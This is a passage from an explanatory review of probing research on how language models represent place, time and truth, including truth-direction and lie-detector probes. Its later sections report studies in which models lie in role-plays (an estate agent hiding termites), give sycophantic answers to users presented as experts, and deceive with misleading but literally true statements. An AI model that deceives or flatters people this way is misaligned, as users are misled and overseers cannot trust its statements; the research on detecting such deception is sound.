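If the model had only country directions, the remaining activations would contain nothing about position and the correlations would be zero. Llama-2 7B must therefore have some geographical information finer than country. That information could still consist of membership features for provinces and cities, so the result does not establish that the model has a continuous map.

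### A mesh of reference points

If Gurnee and Tegmark are right in their conjecture that the model stores places on a mesh of reference points, each point has its own direction $u_k$, and a place's activation is roughly a weighted sum of the nearest ones:

$$x \approx \sum_k a_k u_k$$

Suppose Paris and Marseille are reference points. Avignon, which is much closer to Marseille, might be five parts Marseille and one part Paris. A probe that gives each reference point its own latitude predicts (5 × 43 + 49) / 6 = 44 degrees for Avignon, which is correct. Country membership alone gives 46. Coarser reference points could do the same for whole regions.

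On this account, the map would come partly from the model, which would supply the information about which places are near each other, and partly from the probe, which would supply the degrees of latitude and longitude. This would also explain why held-out countries end up in roughly the right direction, since a held-out country would still share some coarse reference points with its neighbours. Gurnee and Tegmark did not test the conjecture, but they suggested looking for the reference points with sparse autoencoders and checking at successive stages of training whether separate "is in place X" features gradually organise into a coherent geometry.

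### Letting the probe choose its own target

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, took another approach and asked which functions of place or date are easiest to read from the activations. An ordinary probe has a fixed target, such as the year. The Manifold Probe instead looks for a smooth function $f$ of the year, together with the weights that predict it:

$$\min_{f,\,w,\,b} \; \sum_i \left( f(z_i) - w \cdot x_i - b \right)^2 + \lambda_w \lVert w \rVert^2 + \lambda_f \int f''(z)^2 \, dz$$

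Here $x_i$ is the activation and $z_i$ is the year. The last term penalises functions that bend sharply. Without a further condition the probe could set everything to zero and make no errors, so $f$ must have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. After finding the most predictable function, the probe looks for the next one that is uncorrelated with it, and so on. A second stage finds the direction $u_k$ that goes with each function $f_k$. The sum

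$$\hat\phi(z) = u_1 f_1(z) + u_2 f_2(z) + \dots + u_d f_d(z)$$

then traces a curve through activation space as the year changes. With latitude and longitude in place of the year, it traces a curved sheet.

If the model stored dates along one straight axis, a linear probe could read the year but could not pick out a decade in the middle. A weighted sum needs a second direction to score high for the 1970s and low for both the 1950s and the 2010s. Modell fitted the probe to Llama-2 7B on 29,503 songs, films and books, and on 17,381 US places, all from the same datasets, using half of each for training. The probe could read several functions in both cases.

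For time, the most predictable function was almost exactly the plain date, so the original linear probe had found the most readable feature, though not the only one. Modell took the top five functions and rotated them so that each was close to zero over most of the range. The rotated functions approximately separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, with R-squared between 0.34 and 0.44 on test data. The geometry is similar to a spiral staircase, where height alone gives a climber's position on the stairs even though the path is not straight.

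For US places, the best function was easier to predict than either latitude or longitude, and three functions were much easier to predict than the rest. After rotation, many of the top 32 functions were concentrated on individual states. These are much like the membership features in the original objection, with states instead of countries. The manifold probe's results therefore support a date axis within a curved representation of time, but they don't support a special status for latitude and longitude in the model's representation of space.

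The decades and states need some caution. A rotation that favours functions close to zero almost everywhere will tend to cut any curved line or sheet into patches, whether or not the model has separate features for them. The underlying statistical model also assumes that the date is independent of everything else in the activation. This is plainly untrue of music, where a feature for the 1970s might partly be a feature for disco. And Modell did not hold out whole decades or states, so the good test scores don't show that the curves extend to unfamiliar ones. (The same study also steered the model along the time curve, which concerns whether the model uses it.)

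### Generalising to unfamiliar places

Chu and colleagues focused on the difference between memory and generalisation in their experiments on describing places in Los Angeles and London. They divided each city into a grid and withheld a random fifth of the cells from training. The cells were about half a kilometre wide in Los Angeles and just over a kilometre wide in London.

One version of the fine-tuned models received each location as the identifier of its grid cell. These identifiers don't indicate which cells are neighbours, much as separate country directions at right angles don't indicate which countries are. For Qwen3.5-9B in Los Angeles, the identifiers scored 0.559 for similarity to the real descriptions at training locations, close to the 0.562 for coordinates written as digits and the 0.554 for a continuous location vector. In the withheld cells, the identifiers' score fell to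 0.493, below the 0.521 that Chu and colleagues got by copying descriptions from the four nearest training locations. Digits scored 0.535 there, and the continuous vector scored 0.543.

As in the six-city example, membership labels were enough in familiar regions but failed in new ones. The other two encodings did better than copying, so the models had learned something about how descriptions vary across a city. But the differences were small, and the gaps to bridge were often only a few hundred metres.

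Chu and colleagues also looked for spatial structure without fitting a probe to coordinates. They ran the models on a grid of locations, sorted the activations into ten clusters and coloured a map by cluster. The clustering uses no coordinates, so it can't create a map from labels. The untuned models produced almost random patterns. The models trained on continuous vectors produced connected regions with clear boundaries. But these vectors already place neighbouring locations close together, so the models only had to preserve the arrangement in their input.

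## What did probes for true and false statements find?

A place's latitude is the same in any sentence that names it, but truth depends on the whole statement, so a model has to work it out from the subject, the claim and any "not" in between. Models may learn to do this because it would help them predict the next words. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) point out in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* that text after "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to correct the mistake, whereas text after "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to move on to other planets.

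### The first classifiers

Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 statements on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, they turned a row from a table of facts into a true sentence, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", then made a false sentence by replacing the value with one from another row. They ran the statements through Llama-2 7B and OPT-6.7b, an older open model from Facebook, and stored the last token's activations at five layers. Their classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers rather than a linear probe. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth.

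At the best of the five layers, average accuracy was 71% for OPT and 83% for Llama-2. With Llama-2, accuracy ranged from 92% for cities to 69% for chemical elements, and Azaria and Mitchell suspect that the models' training text contains more information about cities. The same kind of classifier scored only 54% when they trained it on sentence vectors from BERT, which suggests that the wording of true sentences on five topics is of little use for classifying statements on a sixth.

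The classifier did worse on 245 sentences that OPT had written. Its ranking carried over to these sentences better than its cutoff did, with an AUROC of 0.76 but an accuracy of at most 64%. It labeled about 70% of the sentences true when fewer than half were. Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.88, a value chosen on a separate part of the data, increased accuracy to 71%.

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) used linear probes to look for truth in individual attention heads, a smaller part of the network. Each attention block has several heads, which move information between tokens separately. Li and colleagues fitted a separate probe to the output of every head in LLaMA-7B, the predecessor of Llama-2. They used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions designed to attract answers based on common misconceptions, and paired each question with several true and false answers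 to make 5,918 question-answer pairs. Probes on many heads did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy. A probe on all the heads together reached only 84.4%, so one head contained almost all the information that a linear probe could find.

Li and colleagues report a 40% gap between the accuracy of the probe and that of the model's own answers, and take it as evidence that the model has knowledge it does not express. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though. The benchmark has more false answers than true ones, so a probe that labels every pair "false" would be right about 56% of the time, while a model writing a free answer has no such baseline. When Li and colleagues shifted the activations of selected heads along the directions they had found, the models gave more truthful answers.

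Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) had searched for such a direction even earlier, without truth labels, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method answered yes–no questions with 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers.

It was unclear how general these results were. A classifier that detects truth should work on negated statements as well as affirmative ones. Azaria and Mitchell had trained theirs only on affirmative statements, and *Truth is Universal* (2024) reports that Levinstein and Herrmann found it failed on negated ones.

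### A narrow definition of truth

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, responded by using simpler statements. They defined truth as the factual correctness of a declarative sentence. This definition excludes sincerity, obedience to instructions, and the correctness of an answer to a question, which Li and colleagues had studied. They wanted to find out whether a model represents truth in the same way across different subjects and sentence forms. They chose facts that the models had very likely learned, such as "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'", so that a probe's failure would be unlikely to reflect a gap in the model's knowledge.

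Each dataset has one template and one topic. The first consists of statements that a city is in a country, using cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants. To make the false statements, Marks and Tegmark sampled wrong countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements. Otherwise most sentences ending in "China" might have been true, and a probe could have scored well by recognising China. The second dataset consists of statements about what Spanish words mean in English. Marks, who speaks Spanish, removed the ambiguous words by hand. Both datasets also have a version negated with "not".

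Two more datasets compare numbers. One has 1,980 sentences of the form "x is larger than y", and the other has as many with "smaller". The numbers run from fifty-one to ninety-nine, excluding multiples of ten. Marks and Tegmark avoided small numbers because the gap between one and ten is much bigger in the model's activations than the gap between fifty and sixty, and would have dominated their plots.

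The conjunctions ("It is the case both that … and that …") combine two independently chosen city statements. If each part were true half the time, only a quarter of the conjunctions would be true, so Marks and Tegmark made each part true with probability $1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.71, which makes half the conjunctions true. For statements with "or", they used a probability of 0.29, which again makes half of them true. Both datasets are easier than they look, because a probe that detects the truth of only one part would still be right 79% of the time.

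They also tested on three messier collections from earlier work, including Azaria and Mitchell's company statements. Some sentences in these collections are ambiguous, such as "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable."

### Swapping Chicago for Toronto

Before fitting any probes, Marks and Tegmark had to choose which activations to use, because a ten-token sentence has hundreds of them in Llama-2 13B. They chose by *patching*, a kind of intervention that copies an activation from one run of the model into another.

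They gave the model a prompt with two statements about cities, each labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and a request for its label. In a second prompt they replaced Chicago with Toronto, which makes the last statement true. They ran the model on the Toronto prompt and saved every activation. Then they ran it on the Chicago prompt again and again, each time replacing a single activation with its Toronto counterpart and letting the later layers continue from there. After each run they recorded

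$$\log P(\text{TRUE}) - \log P(\text{FALSE})$$

for the next token. If this number rose a lot, the replaced activation carried information that mattered for the answer.

Replacing most activations made little difference, and the ones that mattered fell into three groups. The first is at the name of the city and probably encodes which city it is. The third encodes the answer, since applying the model's output step directly to these activations gives words like "true". The second is at the final word of the statement and the full stop after it. Marks and Tegmark inferred from this group's position that it holds information about the whole statement, and from its effect that this includes whether the statement is true. They took the activations for their probes from the latest layer in this group. In the 13B model that is layer 15, at the full stop.

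The full stop had also been the better token for dating headlines. But the 70B model collected information there for the city statements and not for the translations, so models don't always do this. Patching also moves everything in an activation at once, so the full stop might have carried the information that Toronto and Canada belong together rather than whether the statement was true. That would be enough to get this statement right, but it would give the wrong answer if the statement contained "not".

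### Pictures of true and false statements

Marks and Tegmark gave the models statements without examples or any mention of truth, then plotted the activations for each dataset on their two largest principal components. In the 13B and 70B models, true and false statements formed visibly separate groups. Principal components are computed without the labels, so the separation can't come from fitting a probe to the labels. It is less surprising, though, given that Marks and Tegmark had designed the datasets so that little besides truth would vary.

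The direction that separated true from false statements sometimes differed between datasets. The main axis for the city statements also separated true from false in several other datasets. For number comparisons, the result depended on model size. In the 7B model, sentences grouped by superficial features, such as whether they contained "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false sentences separated within both the "larger" and "smaller" sets, but in opposite directions, so a probe fitted to one set would label the other backwards. In the 70B model, both sets separated in the same direction.

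In the early layers of the 13B model, the direction separating true from false city statements was opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions were at right angles around layer 12 and the same in later layers.

Marks and Tegmark explain these patterns with two features. One is truth. The other is something like close association, which links Paris with France whether or not the sentence contains "not". Let $u$ and $v$ be perpendicular directions for truth and association, with strengths $a$ and $b$. For plain city statements, the two features rise and fall together, so the difference between true and false is proportional to $au + bv$. For negated statements, the true ones pair a city with a country it has nothing to do with, and the difference is proportional to $au - bv$. The cosine of the angle between these axes is

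$$\cos\varphi = \frac{a^2 - b^2}{a^2 + b^2}$$

If association is much stronger than truth, the cosine is close to −1 and the axes point in nearly opposite directions. If the two are equally strong, the cosine is 0, and if truth is much stronger, it is close to 1. All three pictures could therefore come from one model in which truth gradually becomes stronger relative to association. For numbers, the second feature might be whether the first number is bigger, which makes a sentence with "larger" true and one with "smaller" false.

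This also suggests improving a probe by training it on equal numbers of statements and their negations. Association is then as common among the false statements as among the true ones, so it cancels out in the averages and leaves $u$. But the algebra does not show that $u$ is truth, because $u$ could be any feature that correlates with truth in both sets.

### The mass-mean probe

In averaging the activations, Marks and Tegmark departed from the usual practice of fitting a truth probe by logistic regression. Their *mass-mean probe* uses the difference between the average activations of true and false statements, $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$:

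$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta \cdot x}}$$

Logistic regression finds the direction that best separates true statements from false ones, which may not be the direction along which the model represents truth. For example, suppose an activation has only two numbers, and a true statement adds 1 to the first number while a false one subtracts 1 from it. Suppose the fame of the city also adds the same amount to both numbers, which is −2 for an obscure city, 0 for an average one and 2 for a famous one. Truth then lies along (1, 0) and fame along (1, 1), which are not at right angles.

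| Statement | Activation | Score with (2, 0) | Score with (1, −1) | Score with (9, −8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, obscure city | (−1, −2) | −2 | 1 | 7 |
| True, average city | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| True, famous city | (3, 2) | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| False, obscure city | (−3, −2) | −6 | −1 | −11 |
| False, average city | (−1, 0) | −2 | −1 | −9 |
| False, famous city | (1, 2) | 2 | −1 | −7 |

The average true activation is (1, 0) and the average false one is (−1, 0), so the mass-mean direction is (2, 0), exactly along the truth direction. Without a penalty on large weights, logistic regression converges to the direction of (1, −1), which leaves the widest gap between the classes. This direction classifies all six cases correctly because it cancels the effect of fame, but it is 45 degrees away from the truth direction. If we add (2, 0) to the activation for a false statement about an obscure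 city, we get the activation for a true statement about an obscure city. If we add (1, −1) instead, we get (−2, −3), the activation for a true statement about an even more obscure city.

The mass-mean direction has the opposite weakness. It gets two of the six cases wrong, calling the true statement about an obscure city false and the false one about a famous city true. Marks and Tegmark therefore add a correction when the test data resemble the training data:

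$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta^\top \Sigma^{-1} x}}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations after subtracting each class's own average, so it describes how statements vary for reasons other than truth. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which they vary a lot. In the example, fame contributes a variance of 8/3 to each number. If unrelated noise adds another 1/3, then

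$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 8/3 \\ 8/3 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1}\theta \;\propto\; \begin{pmatrix} 9 \\ -8 \end{pmatrix}$$

and, as the last column of the table shows, the probe now classifies all six cases correctly. This direction is close to the one from logistic regression, and Marks and Tegmark prove that the two coincide on average if both classes follow bell curves with the same covariance. Their method keeps $\theta$ as the candidate for the truth direction and uses the corrected version only to draw a boundary.

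Li and colleagues had already found that shifting LLaMA-7B's activations along the difference of averages raised its TruthfulQA score from 30.5% to 42.3%, while shifting them along the probe's weights raised it only to 34.8%.

### From numbers to Spanish

The transfer tests were the main evidence that one direction works for different kinds of statements. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on city statements or number comparisons, either alone or together with their opposites, and tested them on all the other datasets. They compared mass-mean probes with logistic regression and Burns and colleagues' method. On new datasets, they used the mass-mean probe without the covariance correction.

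In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained on both kinds of number comparison scored above 95% on the Spanish translations with every training method. The comparisons and translations differ in subject and sentence structure. A probe that had learned only about the size of numbers could not have told true translations from false ones, so the models must represent something that true comparisons share with true translations.

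Adding the opposite statements to the training data improved transfer, as the two-feature account predicts. For the city statements, most of the gain came on negated translations. The gain for the number comparisons is more interesting, because neither the "larger" nor the "smaller" sentences look much like anything in the other datasets. Transfer was also better in the larger models. But mass-mean probes trained on cities and their negations did poorly in the 70B model, and Marks and Tegmark could not explain why.

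They also centred the data by subtracting the average activation, and gave the probes no constant term. If they centred each test set on its own average, as they did for the pictures, the cutoff would have moved to the middle of the new data. The scores would then be good evidence about the direction, but would overstate how well the same probe could label a single statement from an unfamiliar source.

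### True statements and probable ones

Language models are trained to predict probable text, and true sentences are often more probable than false ones, so a probe trained to detect truth might be detecting probability instead. Azaria and Mitchell argued that a sentence's probability is a poor guide to its truth because it depends heavily on the sentence's length and on how common its words are. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" about 18,000 times the probability of "The world is round and rotates", but their classifier gave the first a truth score of 0.03 and the second 0.62.

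In templated sentences, however, length and wording hardly vary, and truth and probability are closely correlated. Marks and Tegmark found that the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability Llama-2 70B gave it was 0.85 for city statements and 0.95 for translations. Negation reversed the relationship, to −0.63 for cities and −0.89 for translations. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model still gave "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the sentence false.

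To compare truth with probability directly, Marks and Tegmark built a dataset of 10,000 texts that had nothing to do with facts. An earlier LLaMA model wrote passages of up to 100 tokens, each ending in either the most probable token or the hundredth most probable. They trained probes to tell the two kinds of text apart, then tested the probes on true and false statements. The probes did well on some datasets, including the translations, but scored below chance on others, particularly where truth and probability are negatively correlated. This is the expected result for a probe that detects probability, and it shows that the direction for probable text is not a general truth direction.

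Some successful truth probes may still rely on probability. The most striking transfer result, from numbers to translations, was on the dataset where the correlation between truth and probability is 0.95, so a probe that relied on probability could also have scored well. The negated translations are a much better test, because such a probe would label most of them backwards. The improvement on that dataset after training on negated city statements is therefore stronger evidence for something beyond probability than the 95% transfer result. It also shows that training on plain city statements had not been enough.

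In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) repeated the probable-text test on a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. They compared mass-mean probes on ordinary activations with probes on "centroids", which summarise how a block of the network responds to small changes in its input. When they trained both kinds of probe on probable and improbable text, the centroid probes transferred better to true and false statements. Walker and colleagues take this to mean that centroids capture the act of producing a truthful statement. Centroids may instead make it easier to find whatever truth and probability have in common.

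### Widely believed statements and other models

Marks and Tegmark note that their statements are all simple and uncontroversial, so the data can't separate "true" from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". Nearly everyone with an opinion agrees, for example, that Toronto is in Canada. To separate truth from common belief, a dataset would need true statements that most people reject and false ones that most people accept. TruthfulQA contains such cases, and the 83.3% that Li and colleagues obtained on it is some evidence that their probe detects more than common belief. But TruthfulQA's accepted answers include "I have no comment", which a probe could learn to recognise without information about the facts.

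The other limit they mention is that they studied only Llama-2. Their results are for models from 2023, and later work suggests that they don't hold for all models. Bao and colleagues (2025) found that some language models lack a consistent truth direction and that more capable models have a stronger one, much as Marks and Tegmark had found when they compared models of different sizes.

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) applied a similar difference of averages to five Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Using only fifty labelled questions, they chose the right answer on TruthfulQA 72% to 81% of the time, compared with 29% to 40% when they chose the model's most probable answer. They studied answers to questions, which Marks and Tegmark had deliberately left out, and found that the direction for correctness varied between sets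 of questions. In the smallest Llama and Qwen models, the directions for science questions, school biology and TruthfulQA were almost at right angles to one another. A direction fitted to the science questions helped with other factual subjects but not with TruthfulQA.

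## Is it truth that these probes detect, or something that goes with it?

A classifier for truth should change its label when somebody adds "not" to a sentence. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested whether Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers do this. They rebuilt the classifiers using activations from layers 52, 56 and 60 of the 60-layer LLaMA 30b. Accuracy was 81% to 83% on scientific facts, a topic absent from the classifiers' training data. They then negated some of these facts, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", for example. Accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than guessing.

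A classifier with no information about negated sentences would be right about half the time. One that ignored the word "not" would be right about 18% of the time, because negation would turn almost all its correct answers into wrong ones. The actual scores lie in between, so the classifiers probably relied partly on whether the earth and the orbit belong together, with or without the "not".

Levinstein and Herrmann next added the plain versions of the test facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, and trained new classifiers. Accuracy on the negated facts was still only 53% to 60%. They concluded that the original classifiers had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere. The second experiment is weaker evidence than the first, though. The other training sets contained about 16,000 statements, very few of them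 negated, so a classifier could ignore "not" and lose hardly any accuracy in training.

### Properties that coincide with truth

Their other argument doesn't depend on these scores. A supervised probe learns to predict labels, and researchers can label only statements whose truth is settled, which excludes "France is hexagonal" and "We are morally responsible for our choices". For the remaining statements, many properties other than truth would produce nearly the same labels. Levinstein and Herrmann list eleven, including being true and free of negation, being true and commonly believed, and being accepted by the scientific community. A probe for any of these would have done well on the original datasets.

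Better data can rule out some of these properties. Negated statements rule out the first, and common misconceptions help with the second. But to separate truth from what scientists accept, researchers would need true statements that scientists reject, and nobody can label those reliably. Any classifier trained on finite data has some version of this problem, but it is worse for truth because the most informative examples are the ones that lack reliable labels. Those are also the statements for which a truth probe would be most useful. A defender could fairly reply that a model is unlikely to compute some of the alternatives, such as "believed by person X".

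Even a probe that predicts truth perfectly might not reveal what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. You could make excellent forecasts by reversing his tips, but those forecasts would not be his beliefs. Following the philosopher Harding, they propose three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent truth: it carries information about truth, the model uses it, and it can be mistaken. A probe's accuracy is direct evidence only for the first condition.

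### Two directions instead of one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler offered a repair for the negation failure in *Truth is Universal*. They collected statements on six topics, each in a plain and a negated version, and approximated every activation in Llama-3-8B as

$$a \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation for the dataset, $\tau$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is 1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction $t_G$ points from false to true for both plain and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ points from false to true for plain statements but from true to false for negated ones. Since $\tau p$ is 1 whenever the claim would be true with any "not" removed, $t_P$ plays the same role as the association feature in Marks and Tegmark's account.

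Suppose $t_G$ is (1, 0) and $t_P$ is (0, 2), and we subtract $\mu$ from every activation. A difference-of-averages probe trained only on plain statements has the direction (2, 4). One trained on equal numbers of plain and negated statements has the direction (2, 0), because the contributions of $t_P$ cancel.

| Statement | Label | Activation | Score, trained on plain only | Score, trained on both |
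|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan | False | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan | True | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France | False | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

The first probe gets both negated statements wrong, and the second gets all four right. If the two directions are perpendicular, the first probe's score for a true negated statement is proportional to

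$$\lVert t_G \rVert^2 - \lVert t_P \rVert^2$$

The probe therefore labels negated statements backwards when $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$, performs at chance when the two are equally long, and labels the statements correctly when $t_G$ is longer.

In Llama-3-8B, $t_G$ separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, and it also worked on sentences with "and" or "or" and on German translations. The researchers built a classifier from $t_G$ and a second direction that detects whether a sentence is negated, because affirmative and negated statements need slightly different cutoffs. The classifier was right 94% of the time on topics left out of training. Ordinary logistic regression on the same balanced data did equally well, so most of the improvement came from the choice of training data.

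The new classifier had a clearer advantage on lies that the model told in role-plays. In one scenario, the model played an estate agent answering a buyer's question about pests. One version of the prompt mentioned hidden termites and a sales target, and the other did not. The classifier labelled 94% of the unambiguous replies correctly, compared with 79% for logistic regression. However, only 104 of the 208 replies were unambiguous. The two versions also differed in whether the agent had a reason to lie, so the classifier may have detected some of the pressure to lie as well as the falsehood.

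When Bürger and his colleagues removed both directions from the activations, a new probe could still tell true from false city statements, but it failed on other topics. The model therefore also has features that correlate with truth only for city statements. The researchers claim only that truth occupies "at least" two dimensions. Their repair addresses one of the eleven properties on Levinstein and Herrmann's list.

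### The same probe at different layers

*Truth is Universal* analysed only layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, where true and false statements were furthest apart. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) fitted probes at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes trained on plain city statements were almost perfect on other plain city statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated city statements, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, which means they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, they ranked negated statements well.

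Such a complete reversal means the early layers already link Paris with France, but the "not" has not yet changed the activations along the probe's direction.

Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explains. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38% and $t_G$ about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%, and by layer 16 $t_G$ explained more than $t_P$, whose share was falling. They conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth directions.

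The objection to the word "universal" is fair, but the results fit the equation. As $t_P$ shrinks relative to $t_G$, the equation predicts reversed rankings first, then chance, then success, and Poulis and colleagues found reversal in the early layers and success in the middle ones. The results do contradict the claim that a model keeps two truth directions of similar importance throughout. The equation also doesn't explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's classifiers failed on negated statements in the last nine layers of LLaMA 30b, where $t_G$ should dominate. That was an older model, and the classifiers were neural networks with several layers, which may have relied on features of particular topics.

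When the model had to work something out, the probes' scores rose only in deeper layers. This happened for arithmetic such as "37 + 15 = 52" and for statements that count the German cities in a list of five. Lists of two cities were easy, probably because the model can check each city separately without counting, but scores dropped when a third city was added. On five-city lists, a probe trained on two-city lists had an AUROC of 0.57, while one trained on five-city lists reached 0.82, so some information about the longer lists was available in a form the first probe missed. Results for the hardest sums are more difficult to interpret because Poulis and colleagues did not check the model's own answers, and it may not have solved those sums.

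Adding instructions to the prompt also changed the truth directions. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the new directions were nearly at right angles to those found without the instructions. Probes trained on arithmetic transferred better to city statements, with an AUROC of 0.96 for those trained on two-step sums. A nonsense sentence in place of the question also shifted the directions, though less, and did not improve transfer in the same way. When they kept the question but dropped "Answer:", the directions stayed close to the original ones.

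So the effect appears only with both the question and the cue to reply. The instructions may make the model assess whether the statement is true. Alternatively, the probe may be detecting the "yes" or "no" that the model is about to output after "Answer:". A correct sum and a true statement about Paris would both lead to "yes", which would explain the improved transfer even if the model had no shared representation of truth.

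### Five kinds of truth

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compared a wider range of statements, mainly in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Some were true by definition ("A triangle has three sides"), some were empirical facts, some followed from logic, and some were true within a work of fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"). Others were ethical, and counted as true if people generally recognise the behaviour as right ("I told the jury the correct information"). Probes trained on any one of these five kinds transferred well to the other four.

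This is the broadest evidence so far for a common direction, but the ethical statements make it harder to call that direction truth. Telling the jury the correct information is good conduct and lying to them is bad, but "I lied to the jury" could still be a true statement. A direction shared by facts about triangles and descriptions of good conduct may represent something more like acceptability than truth.

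Ying and colleagues added two datasets about lying. For the first, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again after introducing the user as an expert who favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the reply as a sycophantic lie. For the second, they told the model to pretend to be dishonest and paired this instruction with true and false statements. They counted the true statements as lies because the user expected false ones.

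Transfer to both datasets almost disappeared, with an AUROC of about 0.55. The second dataset's labels were reversed, so a probe for literal truth should have scored close to 0 on it, and a probe for doing what the user expects should have scored close to 1. The result fits neither prediction, so the instruction to pretend seems to have disrupted whatever the probes had learned. A probe trained on the reversed dataset scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements.

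### A shared direction, or more to fit?

A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, about as well as the best probe trained on a single dataset. Ying and colleagues take this as proof that general truth directions exist even where transfer between pairs of datasets fails. They hypothesize that models have truth directions of every degree of generality, from universal ones to those that work for only one kind of statement.

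However, a probe trained on two kinds of truth together can succeed even if they have no direction in common. Suppose true and false factual statements lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and honest and sycophantic answers at (0, 1) and (0, −1). A probe trained only on the factual statements has the direction (1, 0) and gives every answer a score of 0. A probe trained on both has the direction (1, 1) and classifies all four cases correctly. Each activation has 8,192 numbers, so a probe has many dimensions in which to combine separate directions this way.

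Leaving one kind of statement out of training is a better test. A probe trained only on definitions can't have learned a separate direction for fictional statements, so the transfer among the five kinds is good evidence that they share something. The evidence for sycophancy is poor. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements together reached an AUROC of 0.62 on sycophantic answers. They reached 0.74 in the base model, before it was trained to be a chat assistant. There seems to be some overlap, which chat training reduces, but most of the joint probe's success on sycophancy must come from training on sycophantic examples.

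Ying and colleagues also removed the joint probe's direction from the activations, trained another joint probe on what was left, and repeated this several times. The first five directions all did well on every dataset. A single shared truth feature would be unlikely to produce five such directions at right angles to one another. If each kind of truth has several features of its own, the first probe can combine one feature from each kind, and the next probe can combine another set. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be sums of more specific ones. If so, a general direction exists only in the sense that some set of weights works on every dataset.

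Their erasure experiment is better evidence for partial sharing. They removed everything a linear probe could use to classify one of the five kinds, then retrained probes on the others. These probes remained perfect on their own kind, transferred to some of the other kinds and failed on the rest. If all five kinds depended on a single direction, erasing it would have made the retrained probes fail even on their own kind, and if the kinds shared nothing, the erasure would not have affected transfer among the others.

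The paper also explains transfer through the angle between probe directions $w_A$ and $w_B$, adjusted for $\Sigma$, the covariance of the test activations:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

This quantity predicts the transfer AUROC with an R-squared of 0.98, but it is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Probe B was trained on that kind of data and ranks it almost perfectly, so probe A can do well only if its scores resemble B's. The quantity is useful for comparing probes, but it comes close to measuring transfer a second time.

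Restricting a probe to a few directions can help it transfer to other datasets. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) had small Llama models answer questions as honest and deceptive characters, such as a whistleblower and a spin doctor, and found the main directions along which the characters' activations differed. Probes restricted to three of these directions transferred better between most pairs of deception datasets than probes on the full activations, though some did worse on their own dataset. A probe can therefore transfer poorly because it fits quirks of its training data, even when the model has a more general feature that the probe could have used.

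### Truth, belief and honesty

A statement is true if it matches the world, and a model's output is honest if it matches what the model believes. Suppose a model wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The output "Sydney is the capital" would then be false but honest, while "Canberra is the capital" would be true but dishonest. Most truth datasets can't separate truth from belief because researchers choose facts that the model is likely to get right, as Marks and Tegmark did deliberately.

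The sycophancy dataset has a related problem. A model that changes its answer after a mathematician disagrees may be flattering the user, or it may have treated the mathematician's opinion as evidence. In the second case, the new answer is not a lie, so a good lie detector should not flag it.

Deception doesn't require a false statement either. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) tested three open models and found that some reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. For example, an estate agent who has seen termites could truthfully reply that last year's inspection found none, and a perfect truth probe would label that reply true.

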